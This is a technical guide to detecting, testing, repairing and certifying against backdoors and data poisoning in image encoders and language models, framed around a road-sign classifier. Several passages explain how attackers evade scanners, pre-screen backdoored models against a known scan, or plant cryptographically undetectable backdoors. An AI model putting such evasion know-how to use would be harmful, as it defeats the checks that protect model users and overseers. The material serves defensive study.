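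An attacker who knows the method can also train the model to evade it. When Feng and colleagues penalized an encoder for giving similar outputs to triggered pictures, the smallest pattern grew to 14% of the picture, above the threshold. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which would still be dangerous on the road. A TrojAI team developed a more general technique, GRASP, that changes how the model responds near triggered inputs so that gradient descent no longer leads to the trigger.

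DECREE is still in use. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies backdoors that become active only after fine-tuning, uses DECREE with the same threshold of 0.1.

### Scanners for image-text and language models

Some models take both pictures and text as input, so a trigger can be split between the two. In a dual-key attack on a model that answers questions about pictures, the backdoor activates only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for either one alone finds nothing, so TIJO, a scanner from the TrojAI program, searches for both together. It looks for the visual part in the features the model extracts from objects in the picture, because it can't easily trace the effect of single pixels through the model. On a benchmark of such attacks, TIJO raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The road-sign classifier receives only pictures, so an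 attacker couldn't use a dual-key trigger against it.

Language models are harder to scan by trigger inversion because a search can change a pixel's color gradually but can't move gradually from one word to another. BAIT, another TrojAI scanner, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a secret phrase appears. The sentence appears so often in training that if someone adds "Click" after an ordinary question, the model tends to produce the rest. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and lets the model continue. It reports a backdoor if some continuation has a very high average probability over many unrelated questions.

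BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted older methods. It doesn't require access to the weights, since three of the models were closed and available to the researchers only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But it assumes the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed text. It is less suited to other models TrojAI built, which answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product in new wording each time.

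### TrojAI's hidden tests

A scanner's developers usually choose which models to test it on. TrojAI used independent testers, who created 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. In the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used colored shapes or photo filters as triggers.

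For each round, the testers published some models for the research teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden. A team sent its scanner to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection and returned the scores. Most rounds also had a separate holdout set, because a team that could submit about every 12 hours might gradually tune its scanner to the test set.

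The program first used cross-entropy as its main measure. A scanner gave each model a probability p of being backdoored, and its penalty was −ln(p) if the model was backdoored and −ln(1 − p) if it was clean. A scanner that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. The penalty for giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 is 2.3, but for 0.999 it is 6.9, so a few overconfident mistakes could ruin the score of a scanner that usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and learned never to use exactly 0 or 1. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on the ranking.

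These are some of the results:

| Models scanned | Method | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | Trigger inversion (Indiana) | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | Trigger inversion (SRI) | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.93 | 0.28 |
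| Object detectors, February 2023 | Weight analysis (ICSI) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | Weight analysis (ICSI) | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The change mattered for the Indiana scanner, which ranked the image classifiers better than chance but had a cross-entropy about nine times as high as a coin flip's. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially on larger models.

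ROC-AUC measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but the company has a single encoder and needs a threshold to decide whether to accept it. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 can detect about 70% of backdoored models while flagging 10% of clean ones, but only about 30% while flagging 1%.

### Overfitting

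The testers checked whether scanners had learned general signs of a backdoor or only the peculiarities of one set of models. In the February 2021 image round, scanners often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, which is a sign of overfitting. They did no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not caused overfitting to the test set.

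In a harder test, the testers ran scanners from three successive image rounds on the models from all three rounds. One team's December 2020 scanners did well on that round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's February 2021 scanners also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December models. In a broader analysis, scanners worked well on new architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to training settings, model accuracy and the type of trigger.

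None of the program's rounds used an encoder trained on image-caption pairs, so its scores don't transfer directly to the company's encoder. To estimate how well a scan works on that encoder, the company would need clean and backdoored encoders of the same type and a similar size.

### Natural backdoors

Clean models can contain shortcuts that look like backdoors. If nearly all the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may label anything on grass a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities, because they come from ordinary training data and nobody planted them. Trigger inversion can find a pattern that exploits one and flag a clean model as backdoored.

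The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly called backdoored. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In one round of text classifiers, half of the misflagged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. In several rounds, the misflagged models had also gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. These are only correlations, and most models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

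The testers then tried to create triggers for clean traffic-sign classifiers. They optimized small patches, covering 5 to 15% of a sign, to cause one consistent mistake. They did the same with backdoored classifiers and set aside the patches that reproduced a planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored classifiers, but none succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked.

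The testers concluded from this that natural weaknesses had not distorted TrojAI's scores. According to the final chapter of the same report, however, such weaknesses often led to false alarms. The patch experiment covered only one round and one shape of trigger, so it is weak evidence against false alarms elsewhere.

A TrojAI tool called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scan finds a pattern that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first identifies the neurons that normally distinguish the two classes, by swapping their activity between pictures until the model's answers swap too. It then identifies the neurons that the pattern affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates real features of a speed-limit sign and is natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

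The company shouldn't ignore an alarm just because the cause may be natural. The repeated birthday-cake pictures in CC3M apparently created a working trigger without any attacker, and someone could exploit a similar trigger on a road sign. If a scan recovers a pattern, the engineers can print it, stick it on real signs and measure how often the classifier fails.

### Weaker backdoors

Most scanner tests use backdoors that almost always work, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. A sticker on a stop sign is dangerous even if it fools only one car in five. Backdoors are also likely to be weak when the attacker can poison only a small amount of training data. The TrojAI testers had rejected some models because their triggers failed too often, but later used those models to test scanners that teams had developed for strong backdoors.

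One of these experiments used question-answering models from 2023. The original round included a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.75 on triggered questions, on a scale where 1 means it always gives the attacker's answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every scanner submitted up to March 2024 on these rejected models, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

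The result was much worse for the language models of April 2024. Their triggers originally had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers found 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell short of this, and ran each team's best scanner on them. Four of these scanners had scored a perfect 1.0 in the original round, but on the weaker backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

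Both the perfect scores and the collapse come from tests of few models. The original hidden test also had only 12. If six of them were backdoored and a scanner found all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, with 95% confidence. The backdoors in that round were also unusually easy to spot. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with that backdoor would complete the phrase when given the word "mercury". The question-answering experiment involved many more scanners, but its models were smaller and had a narrower task.

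Neither experiment shows how DECREE would perform on a weak backdoor in an image encoder. The method looks for a pattern that maps nearly all images to the same point, and a trigger that works only a third of the time may not do that. The company should therefore expect a lower detection rate at its low budget of 1,000 poisoned pairs than at its high budget of 400,000.

### Undetectable backdoors

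Better scanners can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats the fine details of an input, such as the last digit of each pixel value, as a possible signature on the rest of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only someone with the attacker's private key can produce valid signatures. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature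 to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Trigger inversion can't succeed because every picture needs its own signature, so there is no common pattern to find. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, and it doesn't cover testers who inspect the model file, where they might notice the added check.

Another construction resists even a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model, called random Fourier features, whose first layer consists of random numbers that never change. Only the last layer learns from data. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, and then trains the last layer honestly. By moving an input a short distance along that direction, the attacker can change the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require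 solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard. For every efficient test T, the theorem states that

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size. In other words, the scan's detection rate is practically the same as its false alarm rate.

These constructions require control over the network's design or its random starting numbers. A malicious supplier has that control, but someone who buys lapsed web domains does not. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that backdoors from web poisoning are undetectable, though it doesn't prove that scanners can find them. It also doesn't cover ordinary CLIP encoders in the stronger case, where the tester can read the weights.

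### The value of a clean scan

Suppose the company scans its encoder and finds nothing. How far this should reassure it depends on three numbers: the probability π that the encoder had a backdoor before the scan, the scan's detection rate d, and its false alarm rate f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If π is 2%, 200 of 10,000 encoders have a backdoor. A scan that detects 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean encoders misses 40 of the 200 and clears 8,820 of the 9,800 clean ones. The chance that a cleared encoder has a backdoor is then 40 in 8,860, or 0.45%. A scan that detects only 20% of backdoors but raises no false alarms misses 160 and clears all 9,800 clean encoders, so a cleared encoder still has a 1.6% chance of having a backdoor. The table gives the results for other values of π.

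| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan (80% detection, 10% false alarms) | After a clean scan (20% detection, no false alarms) | After an alarm (80% detection, 10% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.45% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 8.2% | 47% |

A clean result from the scan with no false alarms is almost no evidence that the encoder is clean, even though that scan may look safer to a buyer. An alarm from it, however, would be conclusive. If the starting probability of a backdoor is 2%, an alarm from the other scan is wrong about six times in seven, so the company should investigate before rejecting the encoder.

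The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has counted how many public encoders contain backdoors. Searches of real web data have found no deliberate attack, but they covered few datasets and methods. About half of TrojAI's models contain backdoors by design, so that share can't be used to estimate how common backdoors are in the encoders people download. The probability also depends on the supplier, since a file from an anonymous account deserves more suspicion than one from a well-known laboratory.

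The detection rate is uncertain because it is an average over attacks the company can't list. DECREE detected 99% of the backdoors in its own evaluation, with about 2% false alarms. If the company's attacker used the kind of backdoor in that evaluation, a clean scan would reduce the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.02%. If there is only a 50% chance that the attacker used that kind, and DECREE flags other kinds no more often than it flags clean models, the probability falls only to about 1%.

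A clean scan may provide no evidence that a model is safe if a malicious supplier ran the same scan first and released backdoored models only if they passed. The detection rate is then zero, and with 10% false alarms, a clean result raises the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 2.2%. The company can make this screening harder by using a scan the supplier is unlikely to have tried, or by choosing its own pictures and settings. Neither measure would help against an undetectable backdoor.

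A second scan helps most if it misses different attacks than the first. If two scans each caught 80% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 10% of clean ones, and their errors were independent, two clean results would reduce the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.1%. The errors of DECREE on the encoder and Neural Cleanse on the finished classifier are not independent, because both search for a small fixed pattern. A backdoor triggered by a photo filter could get past both.

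## Testing the classifier after fine-tuning and after repair

The road-sign company scanned the encoder it downloaded, but it will ship a classifier built on that encoder. Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor in the encoder, leave it working, or activate one that was dormant. The company therefore has to test the finished classifier too, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes the weights, even to repair them.

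### What fine-tuning does to a backdoor

*Poison-then-Hide*, a November 2026 study of dormant backdoors, measured attack success before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned on clean pictures, so any backdoor in the finished classifier came from the pretrained model. Four of the results follow. In them, FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor) is an older attack, and the aerial scenes belong to 45 classes.

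| Attack | Encoder | Fine-tuning pictures | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | CLIP | Aerial scenes | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| FAB | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| Poison-then-Hide | CLIP | Aerial scenes | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Poison-then-Hide | ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes | 0.0% | 87.1% |

A buyer who tested only the pretrained models would have rejected the CLIP encoder in the first row, which fine-tuning made harmless, and accepted the ResNet-50 in the last row. Before fine-tuning, that ResNet-50 labeled only 2% of the aerial scenes correctly, about the same as guessing, so there was no working classifier to test.

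The attack demands a lot of the attacker, who must supply the model, anticipate the buyer's task, and collect pictures for a similar task that includes the target class. When the buyer fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial scenes from the attacker's, the attack still succeeded on 94% of pictures with ResNet-50 and 61% with CLIP. It failed when the attacker prepared for house numbers and the buyer fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Someone who buys lapsed web domains can't carry out this attack, because hiding the backdoor requires control of the weights. But a malicious supplier of encoders to carmakers could easily guess that a customer will classify road signs.

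The company kept its encoder fixed and trained only a classification layer. The study's main experiments updated every layer, and one extra run that updated 2.5% of the parameters still gave 55% attack success. Neither shows what would happen with a fixed encoder. Some older backdoors depend on fixed layers. One that the study cites fell from 99% to 0% attack success when the victim trained the whole network. Keeping the encoder fixed may therefore preserve one kind of backdoor while leaving another inactive. If the engineers later update the encoder, their earlier test results no longer apply.

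### Scans of the fine-tuned models

The researchers also ran published scans on their backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five ResNet-50 models before fine-tuning and one of five afterwards. In the model it flagged, the true target was not among the five classes the scan ranked as most suspicious. DECREE flagged no model at either stage. A newer scan, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five CLIP models the researchers tested it on.

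Five models are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. With 95% confidence, a scan that misses all five could still have a detection rate of up to 45%, and one that catches all five could have a rate as low as 55%. The older scans were also tested on a different network from CLIP-Inspector, and the CLIP-Inspector test included no clean models, so it cannot measure a false alarm rate.

In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested the scan more broadly. They designed it for customers who pay an outside provider to adapt CLIP to their task. For each class c, it searches for a faint pattern over the whole picture that makes 1,000 unrelated, unlabeled pictures look like that class. No pixel value may change by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. Neural Cleanse, which favors small patches, tends to miss such patterns. CLIP-Inspector then gives each class the score

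S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c),

where z_ASR says how far the pattern's success rate lies above the average for all classes, in standard deviations, and z_loss does the same for the error left at the end of the search. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low error. The scan reports a backdoor if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean score.

Jindal and colleagues ran the scan on 50 CLIP classifiers, 40 of them backdoored. It judged 47 correctly, missing two backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean model. Its ROC-AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which did no better than guessing. Only ten of the models were clean, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 39%. The three errors came from datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. Nobody has tested the scan on triggers that are ordinary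 objects or features.

If the company's encoder is a CLIP model, its engineers should run CLIP-Inspector on the finished classifier. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100, a common data-center chip.

### Tests with plausible triggers

A trigger test is more direct than a scan. The engineers add a possible trigger to test photographs and see whether the classifier's answers change. For road signs, they should start with stickers in several colors, shapes and sizes, strips of tape, and graffiti. They should also try triggers from published attacks, such as photo filters and slight warping, and any pattern a scan has recovered. They can add most of these with software, but they should also print the most likely ones and photograph them on real signs, because distance, angle and light change how a sticker looks to a camera.

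*Poison-then-Hide* uses two measures. Let f be the classifier, x_i a test picture with true class y_i, δ the trigger and y* the attacker's target class. For N pictures,

attack success rate = #{i : f(x_i + δ) = y*} / N

flip rate = #{i : y_i ≠ y*, f(x_i) ≠ y*, f(x_i + δ) = y*} / #{i : y_i ≠ y*}.

The symbol # means "the number of". The flip rate excludes pictures that really belong to the target class, and it counts a success only if the classifier gave a different answer without the trigger.

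Suppose the engineers put a sticker on 320 signs, 20 of which are 30 km/h speed-limit signs. The classifier labels 50 of the 320 as "speed limit 30", including all 20 real ones, 3 that it also misreads without the sticker, and 27 that it misreads only with the sticker. The attack success rate is 50 in 320, or 16%, but the flip rate, which excludes the real 30 km/h signs, is 27 in 300, or 9%. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 10.4% and the flip rate only 0.04%, because the model gave nearly all those answers without the trigger too. The 2.0% in the first table probably has the same explanation, since about one aerial scene in 45 belongs to the target class.

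The company doesn't know the attacker's target class, so it should calculate a flip rate for each of the 40 classes. It also needs a control, because any sticker hides part of the sign and can cause errors. If a yellow square flips 9% of signs to one class, while a plain gray square of the same size flips only 1% of signs, spread over many classes, the yellow pattern itself is causing some of the flips.

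If a trigger causes no flips on photographs of 300 different signs, its true flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for a group without errors. This bound applies only to that trigger at the sizes and positions tested. If the company tests 50 triggers and wants all 50 bounds to hold at once, testing 300 signs per trigger gives a bound of 2.3%, and a bound of 1% requires 691 signs per trigger.

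Software makes it practical to test a long list of triggers. Ten shapes in twelve colors, five sizes and nine positions give 5,400 triggers, or 1.62 million pictures at 300 each. A classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second would finish in 27 minutes. The list would still not include the trigger from *Poison-then-Hide*, a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could stick that pattern on a road sign, but an attacker with access to the camera's output could add it to the pictures. The company has to rely on scans to detect such patterns.

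### Accuracy by group

Trigger tests can't find targeted poisoning, so the company also needs its accuracy figures for each class and for conditions such as snow. It should recalculate them on the same photographs after every change to the weights.

An attacker may also target a group of photographs that nobody has named. The engineers can look for one by using an encoder to group similar test photographs into clusters, then measuring accuracy in each cluster. They should use a different encoder from the classifier's, since a poisoned one may scatter the targeted photographs among other signs. Some clusters will have low accuracy by chance. If the classifier misreads 6% of photographs everywhere, one or two of 100 clusters with 100 photographs each will contain at least 12 errors. The engineers should test new photographs of the same kind before concluding that a cluster is a real weakness.

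### Comparison with other encoders

The company has no clean copy of its encoder, but it can train the same classification layer on two encoders from other laboratories and run all three classifiers on the 10,000 test photographs. Its own classifier misclassifies 600 of them. Photographs that all three misclassify are probably just difficult. Those that only the company's classifier misclassifies are worth reviewing, and one person can review even all 600 in under an hour.

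The company can also compare the two classifiers statistically on a group of images chosen beforehand. Suppose it has 300 photographs of speed-limit signs in snow. On 28 of them, its own classifier is wrong and the second one is right, and on two the reverse is true. If both were equally accurate on such signs, the chance of a result at least this bad for the company's classifier would be less than one in a million. The encoder might still be unpoisoned, since its pretraining data may have contained few pictures of snow.

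Small differences are much harder to interpret. Xu, Xu and Zhu (*TARE*, 2026) use an independently trained clean model as a control when measuring repairs. They point out that the difference between two clean models trained with the same recipe averages zero, but a different recipe can introduce a difference that doesn't average out. Encoders from other laboratories are nearly always trained with a different recipe, so a gap of a point or two in overall accuracy is no reason for alarm.

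The other encoders must also come from different data, or all three could share a backdoor and agree on the wrong answer.

The comparison is more informative when the photographs include the trigger. A sticker that causes errors in all three classifiers probably hides an important part of the sign or resembles part of another sign. If the sticker repeatedly makes the company's classifier assign signs to one class but has little effect on the other two classifiers, a backdoor in the company's encoder is a much better explanation.

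### Planted-poison trials

The company still doesn't know how often these tests would catch a real attack. It can estimate this by poisoning copies of the encoder and checking whether its own testers find the poison. Reese and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for TrojAI's repair rounds. NIST again supplied the models without saying which were backdoored, and kept both clean and triggered pictures to score the repairs.

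For the road-sign classifier, a trial could go like this:

1. An auditor makes 20 copies of the encoder. Ten get a short extra training run on image-text pairs that include poison, with a trigger only the auditor knows. The other ten get the same run without the poison.
2. The engineers build a road-sign classifier on each copy, using their normal settings.
3. The auditor checks that the planted backdoors still work, and that the trigger succeeds less than 5% of the time on the clean copies, the limit that Xu and colleagues use in *TARE*.
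4. The testers run the whole procedure on all 20 classifiers and report which ones they would reject.
5. The auditor scores the reports and deletes the poisoned copies so that nobody can ship one by mistake.

If the testers find all ten backdoors, their detection rate for that kind of attack is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 90%, they would have to find 29 of 29. If they reject none of the ten clean copies, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

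These figures apply only to the kinds of poison the auditor planted. A short training run with a concentrated dose also doesn't closely reproduce the effect of 1,000 poisoned pairs among 400 million, and it may produce a backdoor that is easier to find. The auditor should include weak backdoors that succeed only a fifth of the time, because the scanners in TrojAI's language-model round did much worse on weak ones. Some copies should contain targeted poison, such as wrong captions for speed-limit signs in snow, which only the accuracy figures for each group could reveal.

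The copies without planted poison are clean only if the original encoder was. If the testers reject all ten for the same reason, the company should investigate the original before it calls the rejections false alarms.

### Repair and Fidelity

If the tests confirm a backdoor, the simplest remedy is to discard the encoder and train the classification layer on another one. Repair makes more sense when no other encoder is good enough, or as a precaution when the evidence is unclear.

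Pruning switches off parts of the network that respond little to clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor uses them. Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a reference model. A third approach reconstructs the trigger, adds it to pictures with correct labels, and retrains the model on them. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before,

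where ASR is the attack success rate. A score of 1 means that the backdoor is gone and the model has lost no accuracy. For a model that had no backdoor, TrojAI sets the first factor to 1.

The table applies the formula to results from *Poison-then-Hide*. MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector both retrain on reconstructed triggers. The last row is for CLIP models and the others are for ResNet-50.

| Repair | Accuracy | Attack success | Fidelity |
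|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 92.9% → 61.7% | 87.1% → 20.1% | 0.51 |
| Pruning, then clean training | 92.9% → 92.4% | 87.1% → 47.6% | 0.45 |
| MARTINI | 92.2% → 62.0% | 99.5% → 99.9% | 0.00 |
| MARTINI, then clean training | 92.2% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 81.5% | 0.18 |
| CLIP-Inspector | 95.1% → 95.1% | 60.4% → 2.2% | 0.96 |

Pruning seemed to remove most of the backdoor, but it also ruined the classifier's accuracy. More training on clean pictures restored the accuracy but also brought back much of the backdoor. Across the five models, the 95% interval for attack success was 6% to 34% after pruning and 39% to 56% after the extra training. These intervals don't overlap, so the rebound is unlikely to be chance. Pruning the encoder before fine-tuning helped even less, leaving attack success at 60% in the finished classifier.

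Distillation had a similar problem. The distillation method MIMIC reduced attack success in the fine-tuned models to 0.3% when it imitated an encoder known to be clean, but further training on clean data raised it to 6.7%. When MIMIC imitated a pruned model instead, attack success rose from 2.9% after the repair to 25.1% after further training. The road-sign company has no encoder it knows to be clean, so it should expect a result closer to the second.

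CLIP-Inspector's repair worked far better. It left an attack success rate of 2.2%, which is about the share of test pictures that belong to the target class, so the backdoor may be completely gone. When Jindal and colleagues tested the repair on other backdoors, it cut average attack success from 84% to 6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. MARTINI uses the same basic idea, so the difference probably depends on how closely each method reconstructs the real trigger, though the two were tested on different networks.

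Fidelity can hide unacceptable results. The pruned classifier scores higher than the retrained one but misclassifies more than a third of pictures, and no carmaker could use either classifier. The company should set separate limits for accuracy and attack success, and use Fidelity only to rank repairs that meet both. It can't calculate Fidelity for its own encoder unless it knows the trigger, but it can for the copies in a planted-poison trial, where the auditor knows every trigger.

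Filters that reject suspicious inputs need the same care. On the ResNet-50 models, a filter called DeDe cut measured attack success from 87% to 18% by rejecting most pictures of every kind, including 79% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the triggered pictures that the filter let through.

The accuracy half of Fidelity has its own weakness, because a repair can change the accuracy of any model, poisoned or not. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues ran eight repairs on near-identical models without a backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed the model. They also found that the models for three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, were undertrained. Repairs that involve fine-tuning improved these models mostly by finishing their training. Changing only the training schedule for one of the attacks turned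 an average gain of 1.84 points on the clean models into a loss of 0.78.

In the same experiments, forcing Neural Cleanse's repair on a clean model lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. A false alarm could therefore reduce accuracy without removing any backdoor. For the road-sign classifier, a loss of that size would mean 340 more errors in 10,000 photographs.

### Unlearning

Sometimes the laboratory learns which training pictures were poisoned. It could then retrain the encoder without them, but that takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is meant to produce nearly the same model as retraining would by adjusting the existing weights.

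Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method a full list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across the different kinds of poison. The simplest one, further training on the clean data, repaired general damage fairly well. It raised the poisoned image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed to remove targeted poisoning, even when accuracy looked normal.

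Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove. Poison moves the weights further than ordinary training data does, so undoing it takes more steps. It may also move them in directions that training on clean pictures barely affects, so more of that training doesn't move them back. Their evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models.

They also devised a harmless way to check whether unlearning works, which a laboratory could use in its own planted-poison trial. It adds random noise ξ, with standard deviation ε, to some training pictures and keeps a record of the noise. After unlearning, it calculates for each original picture

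I = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|),

where g is the direction in which changing the pixels would increase the model's error fastest. If nothing of the noise remains in the model, the values of I average zero. A clear shift away from zero means that the model still carries traces of the pictures it was supposed to forget. Several methods that passed an older test for forgotten data failed this one.

Investigators seldom find all the poisoned data. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated items did not remove the effect, because the new model learned the same behavior from the rest. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the known poisoned items, removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of them. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024)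 improved the method and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Results are also better when the defender knows the trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start from a backdoored CLIP model with weights θ_b and train it further on 2,000 triggered pictures with the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights θ_(b+t). The difference between the two sets of weights shows which way the backdoor pushes them, so the method moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

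θ_repaired = θ_b − α(θ_(b+t) − θ_b),

with α chosen on a small set of validation pictures. On average, this removed 99% of the attack's success and kept 96% of clean accuracy. With a small patch as the trigger on ImageNet, attack success fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%, which gives a Fidelity of 0.93. The attacker in these experiments had poisoned 3% of the fine-tuning data, so the results may not carry over to a backdoor from pretraining.

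When the trigger is unknown, the method needs a reconstructed one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that another repair method, which also relies on reconstructed triggers, works poorly against attacks whose triggers its reconstruction tool can't recover. A company that repairs its classifier with a recovered pattern should test it afterwards with other triggers too. Otherwise, the test may confirm only that the repair removed the recovered pattern.

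Unlearning can even activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attacker who plants training items that create a backdoor and others that keep it inactive. When the model's owner unlearns the items that keep it inactive, the backdoor starts working, and pruning can then remove it only by greatly reducing the model's accuracy. If the laboratory releases a new version of the encoder after deleting some training pictures, the road-sign company should test it as a new model.

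## Mathematical bounds on the effect of poison

A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction on a particular input would have been the same without the training items an attacker planted, as long as there were no more than a stated number of them. It covers every trigger and every other kind of poison, while the company's trigger tests apply only to the triggers its engineers tried.

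A certificate compares the company's classifier with the ones that the same training procedure would have produced from slightly different data. Unlike the result of an accuracy test, it therefore depends on the training procedure, so the methods below can't certify a model file if nobody can reconstruct its training.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because classifiers also make mistakes without poison. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given poison budget. A missing certificate isn't evidence of an attack. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call a method sound if it declares a prediction safe only when it is safe, and complete if it recognizes every safe prediction. Most certification methods are sound but incomplete, so some predictions they don't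 certify are also safe.

### Partition aggregation

The most popular certificates come from voting. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into k non-overlapping parts, train one model on each part, and let the k models vote on every input. A hash of each item determines its part. For pictures, they added up the pixel values, divided the sum by k and used the remainder. If they had assigned pictures by their order in the training set, inserting one picture would have moved all the later ones into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sorted the pictures in each part and fixed the random seeds.

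Suppose the winning class gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. Inserting or removing one training item changes one part, and so at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. After ρ such changes the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2ρ, so the prediction is safe if

2ρ < n₁ − n₂.

If 2ρ equals the gap, the two classes may tie, and a fixed rule picks the class with the lower number.

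With 50 models, a photograph of a stop sign might get 38 votes for "stop", 9 for "speed limit 50" and 3 for other classes. Fourteen changes could narrow the vote to 24 to 23, and "stop" would still win, but a fifteenth could make it 23 to 24. Altering a picture counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. "Stop" is therefore guaranteed to win with up to seven altered pictures.

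This argument doesn't require knowing which items are poisoned, or whether any are. If an attacker planted at most 14 of the items, the result of the models' vote would have been "stop" without them too. The argument also works for a photograph with a trigger, because the models' votes on that photograph provide its certificate. But certified accuracy measured on ordinary photographs carries over to triggered ones only if the trigger is harmless to a clean model, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. A sticker that covers half the sign would violate this assumption.

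Levine and Feizi tested the method on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs with 43 classes and 39,209 training pictures. They trained 50 models on about 784 pictures each. On average, a single model classified 73.9% of the test pictures correctly, while the vote classified 89.2% correctly. For half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and would have stayed correct after 20 insertions or removals of training pictures. Training took under three minutes per model, or about 2.2 hours in total on one graphics processor.

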